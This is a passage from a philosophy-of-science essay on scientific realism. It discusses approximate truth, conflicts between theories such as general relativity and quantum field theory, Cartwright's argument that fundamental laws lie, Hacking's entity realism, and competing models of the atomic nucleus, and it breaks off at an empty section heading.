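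In *Established Theories*, Rohrlich and Hardin propose a way to make approximate truth more exact. They call a mature theory established once scientists know the limits within which it is valid, and argue that a later theory does not falsify it within those limits. Newton's formula for momentum, for example, is wrong by about half a per cent at a tenth of the speed of light, and by much less at the speed of an aircraft.

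The drawback of retreating to approximate truth, as Lyons points out, is that believing a theory is approximately true means believing it is, strictly speaking, false. He uses the clash between general relativity and quantum field theory to show that nobody can believe all our best theories as they stand. Devitt (2019), in *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy*, replies to Magnus and Callender that the realist's argument concerns only a restricted group of well-established theories. This restriction does not help much here, because general relativity and quantum theory are about as well established as theories get.

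Constructive empiricists are in a better position here than they were with false consequences. Two theories that contradict each other only about unobservable things can both be empirically adequate, so the limit on probabilities does not apply to belief in their adequacy.

### Unresolved conflicts and the aim of science

1. Scientists knowingly leave some conflicts between accepted theories unresolved.
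2. They are right to do so.
3. If they were seeking true theories, they would be wrong to do so.
4. So they are not seeking true theories.

The third premise is the weakest. People who want the truth may put up with a contradiction because they do not yet know how to remove it, or because they have more promising things to work on. A detective can keep two conflicting witness statements on file and still want to know what happened. A conflict that scientists know how to resolve but see no point in resolving would support the premise better.

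The clash between general relativity and quantum field theory, the best-known conflict in physics, is a poor example even of the first premise. Lyons notes that the string theorists Brian Greene and Leonard Susskind and their critics Lee Smolin and Peter Woit disagree about a great deal, but all treat it as the central problem of their field.

How scientists treat conflicts between theories is also evidence of what they want from theories. Hendry (1995) says in *Realism, History and the Quantum Theory* that a realist has to care about any contradiction between theories, taken as descriptions of the world, whereas an instrumentalist need only care if the theories disagree about observations. So if scientists work hard to remove conflicts that make no difference to any observation they can make, they are behaving like realists. This evidence is not conclusive, since an instrumentalist might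 also work to remove such a conflict, expecting it to affect observations one day.

Hendry used historical cases to argue that realist demands, such as the demand that theories fit together, have often helped science progress. One of his cases is quantum chemistry, where the exact equations for a molecule are usually impossible to solve and chemists use simplified models they know to be false. He thinks the only good reason for using these models is that they are approximately true, and he reads chemists' published worries about them as a sign that they want something better than a tool for calculation.

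It is unclear what an aim of science would be. McMullin (2003) argues in *Van Fraassen's Unappreciated Realism* that van Fraassen's claim about the aim of science cannot be about what scientists consciously intend, because a questionnaire could then settle the debate. If so, scientists' tolerance of a conflict does not settle the debate either.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would leave open whether our theories are true. Scientists who wanted only good predictions might still arrive at true theories. Conversely, Lyons denies that we are justified in believing our successful theories to be approximately true, but argues that science seeks truth, a position he calls Socratic scientific realism.

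### Are these only the standard arguments again?

The argument from false consequences begins with ordinary refutation, in which a theory is shown to be false because it implies something false. Realists routinely reason this way. But in these cases scientists go on using the refuted theory successfully, so each case is evidence about how closely success and truth go together.

In this respect the argument resembles the pessimistic induction, but realists have one fewer reply to it. Magnus and Callender point out that the pessimistic induction needs true theories to be about as rare now as they were in the past. Realists can deny this by saying that science has improved, but they cannot give the same answer about false theories that are successful today.

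On the other hand, known errors are less of a problem for realists than unknown ones. According to the pessimistic induction, our best theories probably contain mistakes that nobody has found, perhaps in their central claims. But if we already know where a theory goes wrong, we may still be able to believe the rest of it.

Both arguments depend on how people choose their examples. Norton (2026), in *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism*, objects that the usual lists of failed theories are biased, because philosophers compiled them by looking for failures. He describes how Moti Mizrahi instead took random samples of 40 theories and 40 laws from an inventory of past science, and found that scientists had abandoned 15 per cent of the theories and 12.5 per cent of the laws. Norton doubts that such simple counts support conclusions about other theories. But anyone who says that "many"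 present theories have false consequences is also making a claim about frequency, and needs more than a few striking cases to support it.

The argument from conflict is close to underdetermination, but the rivals usually have different evidence, each from its own domain. It therefore matters what each theory implies about the other's evidence:

- If T₁ gets T₂'s evidence wrong, then the evidence refutes T₁, and this is a case of false consequences.
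- If both theories fit all the evidence, this is a case of underdetermination, though the rivals are ones that scientists really use.
- If each theory is silent about the other's evidence, then present evidence may not decide between them, but later evidence could. Physicists might extend both theories to the same phenomena and find that they make different predictions.

When two successful theories contradict each other, we know that at least one successful theory is false, even if we don't know which. Lyons makes the same point about past theories that contradict present ones. Underdetermination does not have this consequence, because a rival invented to match an accepted theory has no record of successful predictions, so we would learn nothing about successful theories from its being false.

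An argument from conflict also does not depend on the view of evidence that Norton finds behind the usual underdetermination argument. On that view, two hypotheses have equal support whenever they imply the same observations, so the evidence gives us no reason to prefer the ordinary history of the universe to the hypothesis that it began five minutes ago and that our memories of earlier times are false. Norton thinks the evidence strongly favours the ordinary history. Someone who argues from conflict can agree with him, but still has to show that the evidence for the two conflicting theories is about equally good.

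### The conjunction argument for realism

Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd used the relations between theories to argue in the opposite direction. Scientists often combine theories and rely on the result. In an example that Magnus and Callender give, chemists tell us that something is negatively charged, and we expect it to obey the laws that physicists have found for negatively charged things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an objection to anyone who replaces truth with success in observation. It runs roughly as follows:

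1. Scientists who accept two theories feel free to combine them.
2. If T₁ and T₂ are both true, then the combination of T₁ and T₂ is true.
3. If T₁ and T₂ are both empirically adequate, their combination may still imply something false about what we observe.
4. So the practice makes sense if scientists believe that the theories are true, but not if they believe only that the theories are empirically adequate.

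To see why the third step holds, suppose one theory is that a certain crystal contains invisible particles of kind H, and another is that anything containing H-particles glows in the dark. The crystal does not glow. The first theory implies nothing about glowing, and the second implies nothing about the crystal, so neither is wrong about anything observable. But together they falsely imply that the crystal glows.

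Michael Friedman developed a more mathematical version in *Foundations of Space-Time Theories* (1983). For him, a model is a mathematical structure in which a theory's laws hold. Let Σ₁ be the set of all models of T₁, and Σ₂ the set of all models of T₂. A realist thinks what we observe is literally part of some larger structure that the theories describe. If both theories are true of that one structure, it belongs to both sets, and so to their overlap, Σ₁ ∩ Σ₂. An anti-realist claims only that our observations match part of some structure in Σ₁ and part of some structure in Σ₂. These may be different structures, and perhaps nothing in the overlap matches all the observations.

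Muller (2001), in *Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories*, objected to the formal contrast on the grounds that the realist's inference always holds, so requiring it rules nothing out. The anti-realist's inference holds for some pairs of theories and fails for others, depending on the theories' content.

Van Fraassen replied in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that scientists rarely just conjoin two theories. They usually have to correct the theories to combine them, and then treat the result as a new theory that needs testing. Newton, for example, could not simply add Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Galileo's law of falling bodies. In Newton's theory, the planets pull on one another and so depart slightly from Kepler's ellipses, and a falling body's acceleration increases slightly as it approaches the ground. A constructive empiricist also has a good reason to attempt such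 combinations, because a theory adequate to both domains is better than one adequate to only one.

Trout (1992), in *Theory-Conjunction and Mercenary Reliance*, argues that this misses how scientists rely on one another's theories, in a way he calls "mercenary". A physiologist, for instance, often uses a result from physical chemistry without first correcting it or testing it in combination with physiological theory. Trout thinks only a realist can consistently make sense of this reliance, and that it supports more than entity realism, the belief in unobservable things such as electrons without belief in the theories about them. But a constructive empiricist could reply that long experience has shown which borrowed theories work well together.

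The conjunction argument is also a problem for realists who answered the argument from conflict by claiming only that theories are approximately true, because approximately true theories can have false consequences when combined. Suppose that a peg is 10.0 millimetres wide according to one theory, and a hole is 10.1 millimetres wide according to another. Together the theories imply that the peg will fit. If the peg is really 10.1 millimetres wide and the hole 10.0, each theory is right to within about 1 per cent, but the peg does not fit. Lyons gives an example from physics in which the error is much larger. When physicists combine general relativity with quantum field theory to calculate a quantity that governs the expansion of the universe, the answer is too big by about 120 orders of magnitude.

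Theories that are each highly probable may not be highly probable in combination either. If two theories each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true may be only 0.8.

So the contrast between truth and empirical adequacy is real, but it helps only a realist who believes that both theories are exactly true. Other realists have to check each combination, just as van Fraassen says scientists do. Magnus and Callender similarly conclude that some combinations are good practice and others are not, and that telling them apart requires looking at the particular theories.

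### Is unifying power a sign of truth?

A realist might still say that when a single theory does come to cover what several used to cover, its unifying power is a sign of its truth. Margaret Morrison, a philosopher of science at the University of Toronto, criticised Friedman's reliance on conjunction in her doctoral dissertation, *Dimensions of Theory Acceptance*, arguing that it did not fit the way theories develop. In the introduction to her later book, she says that it is a mistake to deny that science has produced unified theories. She doubts, however, that their unity is a reason to believe them.

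According to the usual argument, as Morrison (2000) describes it in *Unification, Realism and Inference*, a unified theory explains phenomena from different domains by showing that they are of the same kind or obey the same laws, and a theory that explains so much is probably true. But Morrison argues in *Unifying Scientific Theories* that unification and explanation often have little to do with each other, because what allows a theory to unify phenomena is not what allows it to explain how they come about.

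Her main example is Maxwell. In 1861 and 1862 he showed that one mechanical ether could carry light as well as electric and magnetic effects. The ether was no longer prominent in his later *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism*. Maxwell still believed in it, but thought there was too little evidence to choose between different accounts of how it worked. His mathematics unified the phenomena without explaining what mechanism produced them. Physicists accepted the theory only after 1887, when Heinrich Hertz's experiments confirmed that electromagnetic waves exist, and they later gave up the ether altogether. Anyone who had believed in the ether because a single one could account for all these effects would have been wrong.

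Muller thought the example proved less than Morrison claimed. Morrison expected an explanation to describe a mechanism, whereas Friedman counted the unification itself as an explanation, so they were partly using the word differently. Muller also said that nobody thinks unification is enough by itself. Theories that would unify the strong nuclear force with the others had existed since the 1970s, but physicists had not accepted them because there was no independent evidence. On his reading, Friedman needed to claim only that, if everything else is equal, scientists will choose a unifying theory over one that does not unify. Maxwell's theory had no otherwise equal competitor that did not unify, so its history could not refute that claim.

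Myrvold (2003) used probability theory to argue that unification can add to a theory's support. Suppose two theories each give a probability of one in ten to a certain observation, and the same to a second observation. Neither observation alone favours either theory. On the first theory the observations are unrelated, so the probability of both is one in a hundred, while on the second theory one guarantees the other, so the probability of both is still one in ten. If we make both observations, they favour the second theory by ten to one.

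One of Myrvold's examples is the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus. In Ptolemy's system, the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all keep pace with the sun, but nothing in the theory requires them to. In Copernicus's system, the earth's yearly motion makes all three planets appear to move backwards, so we can use the behaviour of one to predict that of the others. But Tycho's system, which has the same relative motions, connects the planets in the same way. The additional evidence therefore supports what the two systems have in common and does not show that the earth moves.

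Malcolm Forster, in *Unification and Scientific Realism Revisited* (1986), offered a different reason to think that unification favours realism. Scientists often insist that a quantity is the same in very different experiments, such as the mass of a body in a collision and its mass in orbit, even though they could fit the data more closely by using a different value for each experiment. Forster concluded that anti-realists cannot easily explain this preference for a single value, though he admitted that the realist's explanation was still only intuitive. An anti-realist could reply that the single value is preferable even if all we want is good predictions. A theory with many adjustable values tends to fit the errors in old data and so to predict new data badly.

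If Morrison is right that we can't infer that a theory is true from the fact that it unifies, then anti-realists can't infer that theories are false from the fact that nobody has unified them. Having separate theories for separate subjects doesn't show that any of them is false, unless two of them contradict each other.

### All of science, or one theory at a time?

Frost-Arnold borrowed from Magnus and Callender a distinction between wholesale arguments, which are about science in general, and retail arguments, which are about particular things such as neutrinos. This distinction is relevant to all three versions. Magnus and Callender think the two most famous wholesale arguments, the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction, both leave out the base rate, the proportion of true theories among all those under consideration. In the medical example, a positive result meant only a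 2 per cent chance of illness because the disease was so rare. If true theories are also rare, a successful theory may still be more likely false than true, which undermines the no-miracles argument. Similarly, successful past theories may have been false only because true theories were rarer then, which is a problem for the pessimistic induction.

Doctors can find out how common a disease is because people who have it eventually fall ill, but no such later sign lets us count the true theories. Retail arguments rarely need such a count. When physicists argued about atoms in the early twentieth century, they relied on evidence such as Jean Perrin's experiments on the jittering of tiny particles in liquids, without asking how often theories about atoms turn out to be true. When a retail argument does need a base rate, scientists can find it independently. The physicists who discovered the W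 particle, which carries the weak nuclear force, used other well-tested theories to work out how often different events would resemble the one they were looking for.

The first three steps of the argument from false consequences are retail, since they concern one theory and the evidence against it. The argument becomes wholesale when it adds that many other theories are similar, and it then faces the same problem of finding a representative sample. The argument from conflict is also retail, because it applies only to theories that have a successful rival. It doesn't apply, for example, to the theory that the heart pumps blood round the body, which has no successful rival. The argument about aims is wholesale from the start, because it concerns what scientists in general are trying to do.

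Magnus and Callender accept that the distinction is one of degree. In *How and Why to Localise the Scientific Realism Debate*, Elliott (2023) distinguishes realism about science as a whole from realism about a field, a theory or a single claim, and notes that most philosophers are realists about some parts of science and anti-realists about others. He also argues that a historical test of scientific reasoning has to test a single method, so it could support a general conclusion about science only if all the sciences shared that method.

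It is hard to argue from disunity to anti-realism about science as a whole, because the more disunified science is, the harder it is to generalise from one part of it to the rest. If the sciences differ greatly in their methods, we can infer little about geology from finding that successful theories in nuclear physics are not true. Realists who argue from the success of science as a whole, as Putnam did, have the same problem.

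## Does giving one phenomenon several theoretical treatments show that fundamental laws are not true?

Physicists often have several ways of deriving the same effect, each with its own equations, and use whichever is most convenient. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright argued that this practice undermines the case for believing the fundamental laws of physics. She argued that physicists expect an effect to have one correct causal explanation, but do not ask which derivation is the true one. She concluded that a good explanation gives us reason to believe in the causes it names, such as molecules and electrons, but not in the laws it uses.

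### Many derivations and one causal story

The main statement of the argument is the book's fourth essay, first published as *The Reality of Causes in a World of Instrumental Laws* (Cartwright 1981). Cartwright observed there that empiricists have always been suspicious of causes but not of laws, and she thought they should be suspicious of laws instead.

One of her examples is quantum damping. An atom with extra energy soon loses it to the surrounding electromagnetic field, dropping to a lower energy level and giving off light. The light does not have one exact frequency but covers a narrow band, which is wider the faster the atoms decay. Physicists have several ways to derive the rate of decay and the width of the band, including these:

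- The Weisskopf–Wigner method applies the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, to the atom and the field together. After some approximations, the probability that the atom is still excited at time t comes out as e^(−γt), where γ is the rate of decay.
- A master equation describes the atom alone. It treats the field as a vast reservoir and averages over everything the field might be doing.
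- A Langevin equation adds friction and a random force to the atom's equation of motion, much as a physicist might describe a grain of pollen jostled by the molecules of a liquid.

Theories of the laser are just as varied. Some treat both the light and the atoms quantum mechanically, while others treat only the atoms that way. The simplest track only the numbers of photons and excited atoms.

In his introduction to *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science* (Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens 2008), Carl Hoefer describes the contrast that struck her. Physicists seem to enjoy having many derivations of quantum damping, but would be unhappy with more than one rival account of its cause. Her argument is roughly this:

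1. Physicists explain the same effect equally well with several different sets of equations.
2. They see no need to decide which set is true.
3. So a set of equations can explain an effect well without being true.
4. A causal explanation, by contrast, cannot be correct unless the cause exists.
5. So if we accept a causal explanation, we have to believe in the cause, but we need not believe the equations.

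To illustrate the fourth step, Cartwright described a sick lemon tree she kept in a barrel. She supposed that water collected at the bottom was making it sick, so she drilled a hole, and foul water ran out. If there had been no water, her explanation would have been wrong. She thought that equations, by contrast, organise what we know about many effects, and that there is "nothing about successful organisation that requires truth".

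The book's introduction applies this to the radiometer, which William Crookes invented in the 1870s. It is a small windmill inside a glass bulb with most of the air pumped out. Each vane is black on one side and white on the other, and the vanes turn when light falls on them. Physicists first thought that the light pushed the vanes, but its pressure is much too weak. They then agreed that the remaining gas molecules were responsible, and some suggested that the molecules rebound harder from the warmer black sides. Maxwell argued in 1879 that this would not produce the motion. In his account, the uneven heating sets up stresses in the gas, which make it slide along the vanes and round their edges, turning them.

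Cartwright accepted Maxwell's explanation, so she believed in the molecules and the stresses. But she did not believe Boltzmann's equation, which she named as one of the laws Maxwell used. The equation describes how the positions and speeds of the molecules in a gas change as they move and collide. It includes only collisions between pairs of molecules, and assumes that two molecules about to collide have not influenced each other before. A realist can agree that the equation is not exactly true and still think it very nearly true of a thin gas.

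The radiometer also shows that someone who insists on a single causal story can still accept several causes. Both accounts still had defenders when Cartwright wrote, and both effects could help to turn the vanes, in which case physicists would have to find out how much each contributes. Causal explanations are rivals only if each is offered as the whole explanation, or if they disagree about how much a cause contributes.

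### Phenomenological and fundamental laws

Cartwright does not reject all laws. She takes from physicists the distinction between phenomenological laws, which describe what happens in a particular kind of situation, and fundamental laws, which physicists use to explain many different kinds. Fick's law of 1855, for example, is phenomenological, while Schrödinger's and Maxwell's equations are fundamental. Fick's law relates how fast a substance spreads through a mixture to how steeply its concentration changes. The distinction does not depend on what we can see. Needham (1991) notes in *Duhem and Cartwright on the Truth of Laws* that Cartwright's own example of the physicists' usage is a conference on the "phenomenology" of high-energy particles.

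In her view phenomenological laws can be true because they are so specific. The ideal gas law, PV = RT for a standard amount of gas, uses the same formula for every gas and is only roughly right. Van der Waals's equation is more accurate:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

Its greater accuracy comes from the constants a and b, which differ from gas to gas. Needham doubts that the distinction between phenomenological and fundamental laws is entirely clear. The ideal gas law seems too inaccurate to count as phenomenological, but it is hardly fundamental either.

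If fundamental laws are not true, Cartwright has to say how they explain anything. According to her simulacrum account, a physicist explains an effect by building a model of the situation, and the fundamental laws are true of the objects in the model. The real objects only resemble them, because the model contains idealisations, deliberate falsehoods that make it usable. In Needham's example from chemistry, the Schrödinger equation for an atom with many electrons is too hard to solve, so a chemist may treat an outer electron as if it moved alone, with the others merely shielding it from part of the pull of the nucleus.

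Cartwright offered this to replace the covering-law account, on which we explain an event by deducing it from laws and a description of the circumstances. *How The Laws Of Physics Don't Even Fib*, a reply to her, points out that critics had usually faulted the covering-law account for counting too much as explanation, whereas she faulted it for counting too little.

### Are the treatments rivals?

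The three treatments of quantum damping above are approximations based on the same fundamental laws, which is why they give the same value of γ. Physicists can derive both the master equation and the Langevin equation from the quantum mechanics of the atom and the field together, by assuming that the field is so large that it quickly loses all trace of what the atom did earlier. So physicists can be indifferent among the treatments and still be looking for the truth. Their indifference would be a sign that they were not looking for it if the treatments contradicted each other, because then at most one could be true.

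A physicist who doesn't ask which of the three treatments is true may therefore believe the law behind all of them, which is the law Cartwright doubts.

Physicists are less tolerant of multiple treatments when the treatments are real rivals. In the 1960s and 1970s, Edwin Jaynes and others developed a "neoclassical" theory of how atoms emit light, in which atoms obey quantum mechanics but light does not. It made different predictions from the usual theory, and the experimental evidence counted against it.

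Cartwright had a reply to the claim that the treatments are only approximations. She argued elsewhere in the book that approximations can improve on the law they start from, and exponential decay was one of her examples. Strictly applied, the Schrödinger equation implies that decay is never exactly exponential. In the first moments, the probability that an atom is still excited should be about

1 − (t/T)²

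where T is a fixed time, whereas the exponential law gives about 1 − γt. So the equation implies that decay starts more slowly. Yet experiments had found only the exponential law, and she took this to mean that the approximation was closer to the truth than the equation.

Later evidence favours the equation. The slow start is far too brief to detect in ordinary atomic decay, but in 1997 physicists at the University of Texas observed it in sodium atoms escaping from a trap made of laser light. Cartwright could answer that the experiment shows the equation to be true only in such carefully arranged conditions, which is close to her later view that laws hold only in limited domains. But the result removes one reason for thinking that the approximation is truer than the law.

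### Gravity and electricity

In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* (1980), which became the third essay in the book, Cartwright gave a different argument, intended to show that fundamental laws are false. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies with masses m and m′ at a distance r:

F = Gmm′/r²

where G is a constant. Coulomb's law for the electric force has the same form, with charges in place of masses. In a hydrogen atom, the electric attraction between the proton and the electron is about 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational one, so the total force is nothing like the one Newton's law gives. We could make the law true by adding "if no other forces are at work", but it would then not apply to the atom at all and could not help to explain it. Cartwright called this a trade-off between truth and explanatory power.

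The natural reply is that both forces act, and that we find the total by adding them, taking account of their directions. She answered that the addition is only a way of calculating and that the total force is the only real one. Similarly, a body that has moved north-east has not made one journey north and another east.

Spurrett (2001), in *Cartwright on laws and composition*, objects to Cartwright's assumption that a law must either describe what actually happens or be false. Newton's law of gravitation specifies the force gravity exerts, not how bodies will move. Spurrett imagines a charged body that hangs motionless above the ground because an electric force balances its weight. If only the total force is real, no force acts on the body, and we cannot explain why it stays where it is. Psillos (2003), in *Cartwright's Realist Toil*, similarly argues that the gravitational and electric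 force laws jointly govern a charged body's motion, so we should not expect either law to fit the motion by itself.

Cartwright had answered an earlier version of this objection, by Lewis Creary, who distinguished laws about which influences are at work from laws about what results when they combine. She replied that physicists seldom have general laws of the second kind. Fick's law, for example, covers diffusion due to differences in concentration. If the temperature also varies, physicists have to add a term, and their method for doing so doesn't work for other cases. An engineering colleague told her that the available methods of statistical mechanics could not handle about 90 per cent of engineering systems.

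Spurrett thinks this misses the point, because a law about one influence can be true even if nobody knows how that influence combines with others. This seems right, although such laws may then predict very little.

Cartwright's other example was the carbon atom. A first calculation, which averages out the repulsion between the electrons, gives a single energy level. A second adds what the averaging left out and gives three levels. A third adds the interaction between each electron's spin and its orbital motion, which splits the lowest of the three levels into three, giving five in all. The atom has these five levels, but not the lowest level from the second calculation. She concluded that the electric force does not produce the levels that physicists attribute to it.

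Spurrett replies that this repeats the argument about forces, since it assumes that a cause has no effect unless its separate effect is part of the result. The carbon atom is also a poor example of several equally good treatments, because each calculation corrects the one before it and physicists regard the third as the best.

Needham accepts much of what Cartwright says about how physicists use laws, and he doesn't think it answers her to say that they may be able to solve all their equations exactly in 500 years. Unlike her, though, he takes the law of gravitation to be a truth about what bodies have the power to do, and about what the force would be if gravity acted alone. Cartwright had suggested that the laws could be true of powers, but wrote that "no story I know about causal powers makes a very good start". In her 1989 book *Nature's Capacities and their Measurement*, she made these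 powers central to her account of science and called them capacities. That brought her closer to Needham, although he quotes a passage from the same book in which she still denies that fundamental laws hold even approximately in most cases.

### Hacking's electrons

Ian Hacking reached a similar position by thinking about experiments. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he argued that electrons stop being hypothetical once we can use them systematically to affect other things. His example was a search for quarks, which carry a third or two-thirds of an electron's charge. The experimenters gradually changed the charge on a very cold ball of niobium by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons. They wanted to see whether the ball's charge passed from negative to positive at zero or at a third of an electron's charge. "If you can spray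 them then they are real," Hacking concluded.

This is the best-known argument for entity realism. *Reference, Success and Entity Realism* (Sankey 2012) describes entity realism as a retreat by realists from the truth of theories to the reality of the things those theories mention. *Experimental Realism Reconsidered* (Suárez) identifies its central claim as the view that we can be justified in believing that a thing exists whether or not we are justified in believing our best theory of it.

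Hacking supported that claim with his own version of the argument from plurality. He wrote that members of a team building one large experiment may hold incompatible accounts of the electron, because they use electrons for different purposes and a model that works well for one calculation may be poor for another. He considered the objection that they must all believe some core theory, and answered that they share "common lore, not common core", and that this lore need not amount to a theory.

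But the team can disagree only up to a point. If one member thought that electrons had a positive charge, or that magnetic fields did not deflect them, that person's part of the apparatus would not work. So the members have to agree about the electron's charge, and at least roughly about some of the laws that electrons obey. If we believe what they have to agree on, it makes little difference whether we call it a theory. Their disagreement gives us reason to be agnostic only about the rest of what they say about electrons.

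### Can we believe in causes without believing in laws?

Needham asks what it could mean to say that electrons exist if nothing we say about them is true. Cartwright accepts many causal claims about electrons, for example that they leave tracks in a cloud chamber, but Needham regards these as theoretical truths. Entity realists therefore have to believe some theory, though how much is still in question.

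Psillos argues that believing in a property such as negative charge involves believing in laws, because the laws a property obeys make it the property it is. We could hardly believe that something had a negative charge while denying everything physicists say about how charges behave. Psillos admits that this view of properties is controversial. Cartwright holds instead that a property is a power to cause certain effects, and that any laws depend on such powers. On her view we still have to know what an electron can do in a particular situation, but we needn't believe that one simple equation covers every situation.

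Spurrett gives a more concrete example. We know the charge of the electron from Robert Millikan's experiments on tiny charged drops of oil. In the simplest version, an upward electric force holds a drop still against its weight:

qE = mg

Here q is the charge on the drop, E the strength of the electric field, m the drop's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. We can calculate q from the other three quantities, but only by assuming that the electric force and the weight both act on the drop. Cartwright denied that such separate forces are real, yet anyone who sprays electrons to change a ball's charge by a known amount relies on the result.

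She could reply that the two laws need to be true only of drops in Millikan's apparatus. But she would then be accepting a limited realism about the laws and giving up the claim that neither law is true where both forces are at work.

Her later work on lasers gives some support to both sides. She recounts in *Causation in Physics* (Cartwright 1985) that the physicist Willis Lamb expected a gas laser to be brightest when its cavity was tuned exactly to the natural frequency of its atoms. His calculations in 1961 showed that it could instead be dimmer at that frequency than on either side of it. He delayed publication, partly because he did not know what caused the dip.

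The cause turned out to be the motion of the atoms. The light in the cavity consists of two waves travelling in opposite directions, and a moving atom meets one of them at a slightly higher frequency and the other at a slightly lower one. When the tuning is slightly off, each wave therefore draws energy from a different group of moving atoms. When the tuning is exact, both waves draw on the same group, the atoms that are not moving along the beam, and so they use up its energy faster. Roughly, the light grows until its amplification equals the losses L:

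g/(1 + sI₁) = L when the tuning is off

g/(1 + 2sI₂) = L when it is exact

Here g is the amplification of very weak light, I₁ and I₂ are the final brightnesses, and s measures how quickly the light uses up the atoms' energy. The 2 is there because both waves take energy from the same atoms, and it makes I₂ half of I₁.

Lamb's derivation was accurate and his model realistic, but the derivation did not reveal the cause, which is good evidence that a derivation can succeed without giving a causal explanation. But Cartwright also argued that a theory fully supports a causal story only if physicists can trace the effect back through a rigorous derivation, matching each step to a step in the story, as they can trace the 2 to the two waves. It is hard to see how a derivation could support a causal story in this way if the equations it starts from were not at least approximately true. Cartwright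 does say that theory is only one of several kinds of support for a causal claim, so an entity realist could rely on experiments instead.

Psillos also doubts that Cartwright can infer causes from their effects while rejecting inference to the best explanation. The lemon tree's illness showed there was water in the barrel only if her explanation was correct, and she confirmed it by drilling a hole. We have no equally direct way to check Maxwell's stresses. Cartwright described her method as inference to the most likely cause. But a detailed account of how gas turns the vanes is less likely to be true than the bare claim that gas turns them somehow, because each detail could be wrong. Psillos thinks we want the details because they help us understand the effect, and that Cartwright is therefore relying on how good the explanation is, as other realists do. If so, she can still object that particular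 laws explain without being true, but she needs a separate reason to think that explanation can never support belief in a law.

### How much anti-realism follows?

Having several treatments of one phenomenon does not by itself show that any fundamental law is false. At most it shows that a law's usefulness in explanations is not enough reason to believe it, which leaves us agnostic unless we have other evidence. The argument about gravity and electricity would show that the laws are false, but only if we read each one as describing the total force. On Spurrett's and Needham's readings, it shows that we can seldom predict what will happen from one fundamental law alone, which a realist can accept.

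Even if both arguments succeeded, they would support a much less anti-realist view than van Fraassen's. He is agnostic about electrons, whereas Cartwright believes in them and in much of what physicists say they cause. She also accepts many phenomenological laws, and generalisations in biology, for example that American knife fish hide by day and come out at night. She mainly doubts the general laws that physicists use to explain many different effects, and similar explanatory laws in other sciences.

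She later limited those doubts further. According to Hoefer, she came to think that her real target was the belief that fundamental laws hold everywhere, not scientific realism, and she granted that some of these laws are true in restricted domains. In The Philosophers' Magazine interview *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, she said she was willing to generalise from what had proved to work, but that going further was "a kind of leap of faith".

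## What should we believe when successful models of the same thing contradict each other?

Physicists have more than two dozen models of the atomic nucleus, and most are incompatible with one another. Morrison made them the standard example of the "problem of inconsistent models" in *One Phenomenon, Many Models* (2011). Each model accounts for some of the experimental evidence, so a realist would like to call each one approximately true, but the models describe the nucleus as different sorts of thing, and it can't be all of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, Morrison concluded that the models' predictive success does not justify a realist reading of any of them.

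This question applies the argument from conflict to a single object. If the models contradict each other, at most one of them can be true, so if they are equally credible, none is more likely to be true than false. A realist therefore has to show either that the conflict is less serious than it looks, or that we have good reason to believe one model, or part of one, over the others.

### The liquid drop and lead-208

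A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, called nucleons. Its binding energy is the energy needed to pull them all apart. In the 1930s George Gamow, Niels Bohr and others compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid. The nuclear force has a very short range, so a nucleon attracts only its near neighbours, much as a molecule does in water. This explains why all but the lightest nuclei have about the same density, and why their binding energy is roughly proportional to the number of nucleons.

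Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker turned the comparison into a formula in 1935. For a nucleus with Z protons, N neutrons and A nucleons in all, a common modern version gives the binding energy B in MeV (millions of electronvolts):

B = 15.75A − 17.8A^(2/3) − 0.711Z²/A^(1/3) − 23.7(N − Z)²/A + δ

- The first term is the attraction between neighbours, which grows with the volume of the drop.
- The second corrects for nucleons at the surface, which have fewer neighbours.
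- The third is the electric repulsion between the protons.
- The fourth lowers the binding energy of nuclei with unequal numbers of protons and neutrons.
- The last, δ, is a small bonus of 11.18/√A when Z and N are both even. It is a penalty of the same size when both are odd, and otherwise zero.

Physicists choose the five numerical constants to fit the measured energies of many nuclei. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, so the formula gives

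B = 3,276 − 625 − 807 − 221 + 1 = 1,624 MeV

The measured value is about 1,636 MeV, so the formula is within 1 per cent but 12 MeV too low. It is closer for uranium-238, giving 1,804 MeV when the measured value is 1,802 MeV.

Lead-208 also holds its neutrons unusually tightly. Removing one takes 7.4 MeV, whereas removing one from lead-209 takes only 3.9 MeV. The liquid-drop formula predicts a much smaller drop, from 6.9 to 5.2 MeV. Something about having 126 neutrons makes the nucleus hard to break up, and nothing in the liquid-drop model singles out that number.

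### Shells

Nuclei are unusually stable when they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model* describes these "magic numbers" as a major clue to a quantum model of the nucleus. In 1949 Maria Goeppert Mayer, and independently Hans Jensen and two colleagues, explained them by supposing that each nucleon (proton or neutron) moves in its own orbit under the average pull of all the others. Two identical nucleons can't occupy the same quantum state, so nucleons fill the energy levels from the bottom up. The levels come in groups, or shells, with gaps between them. To get the gaps to fall at the magic numbers, Mayer and Jensen had to assume that a nucleon's energy depends strongly on whether it spins in the same direction as it orbits.

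Lead-208 has exactly enough protons and neutrons to fill a shell of each. Another neutron would have to go above the energy gap over the filled neutron shell, which is why it comes off so easily.

The shells also account for the missing 12 MeV. The liquid-drop formula is a smooth curve through the data for many nuclei, so it averages over the gaps. When a shell is exactly full, all the nucleons lie below the gap, and their total energy is lower than the average would suggest. In 1967 Vilen Strutinsky showed how to calculate the difference. He added up the energies of the nucleons in the actual shell-model levels (E_shell), did the same with the levels smoothed out (E_smooth), and corrected the liquid-drop value:

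B = B_drop + (E_smooth − E_shell)

Calculations of this kind supply roughly the missing amount for lead-208. So the best simple account of this nucleus uses both models, although they appear to contradict each other.

### What the models disagree about

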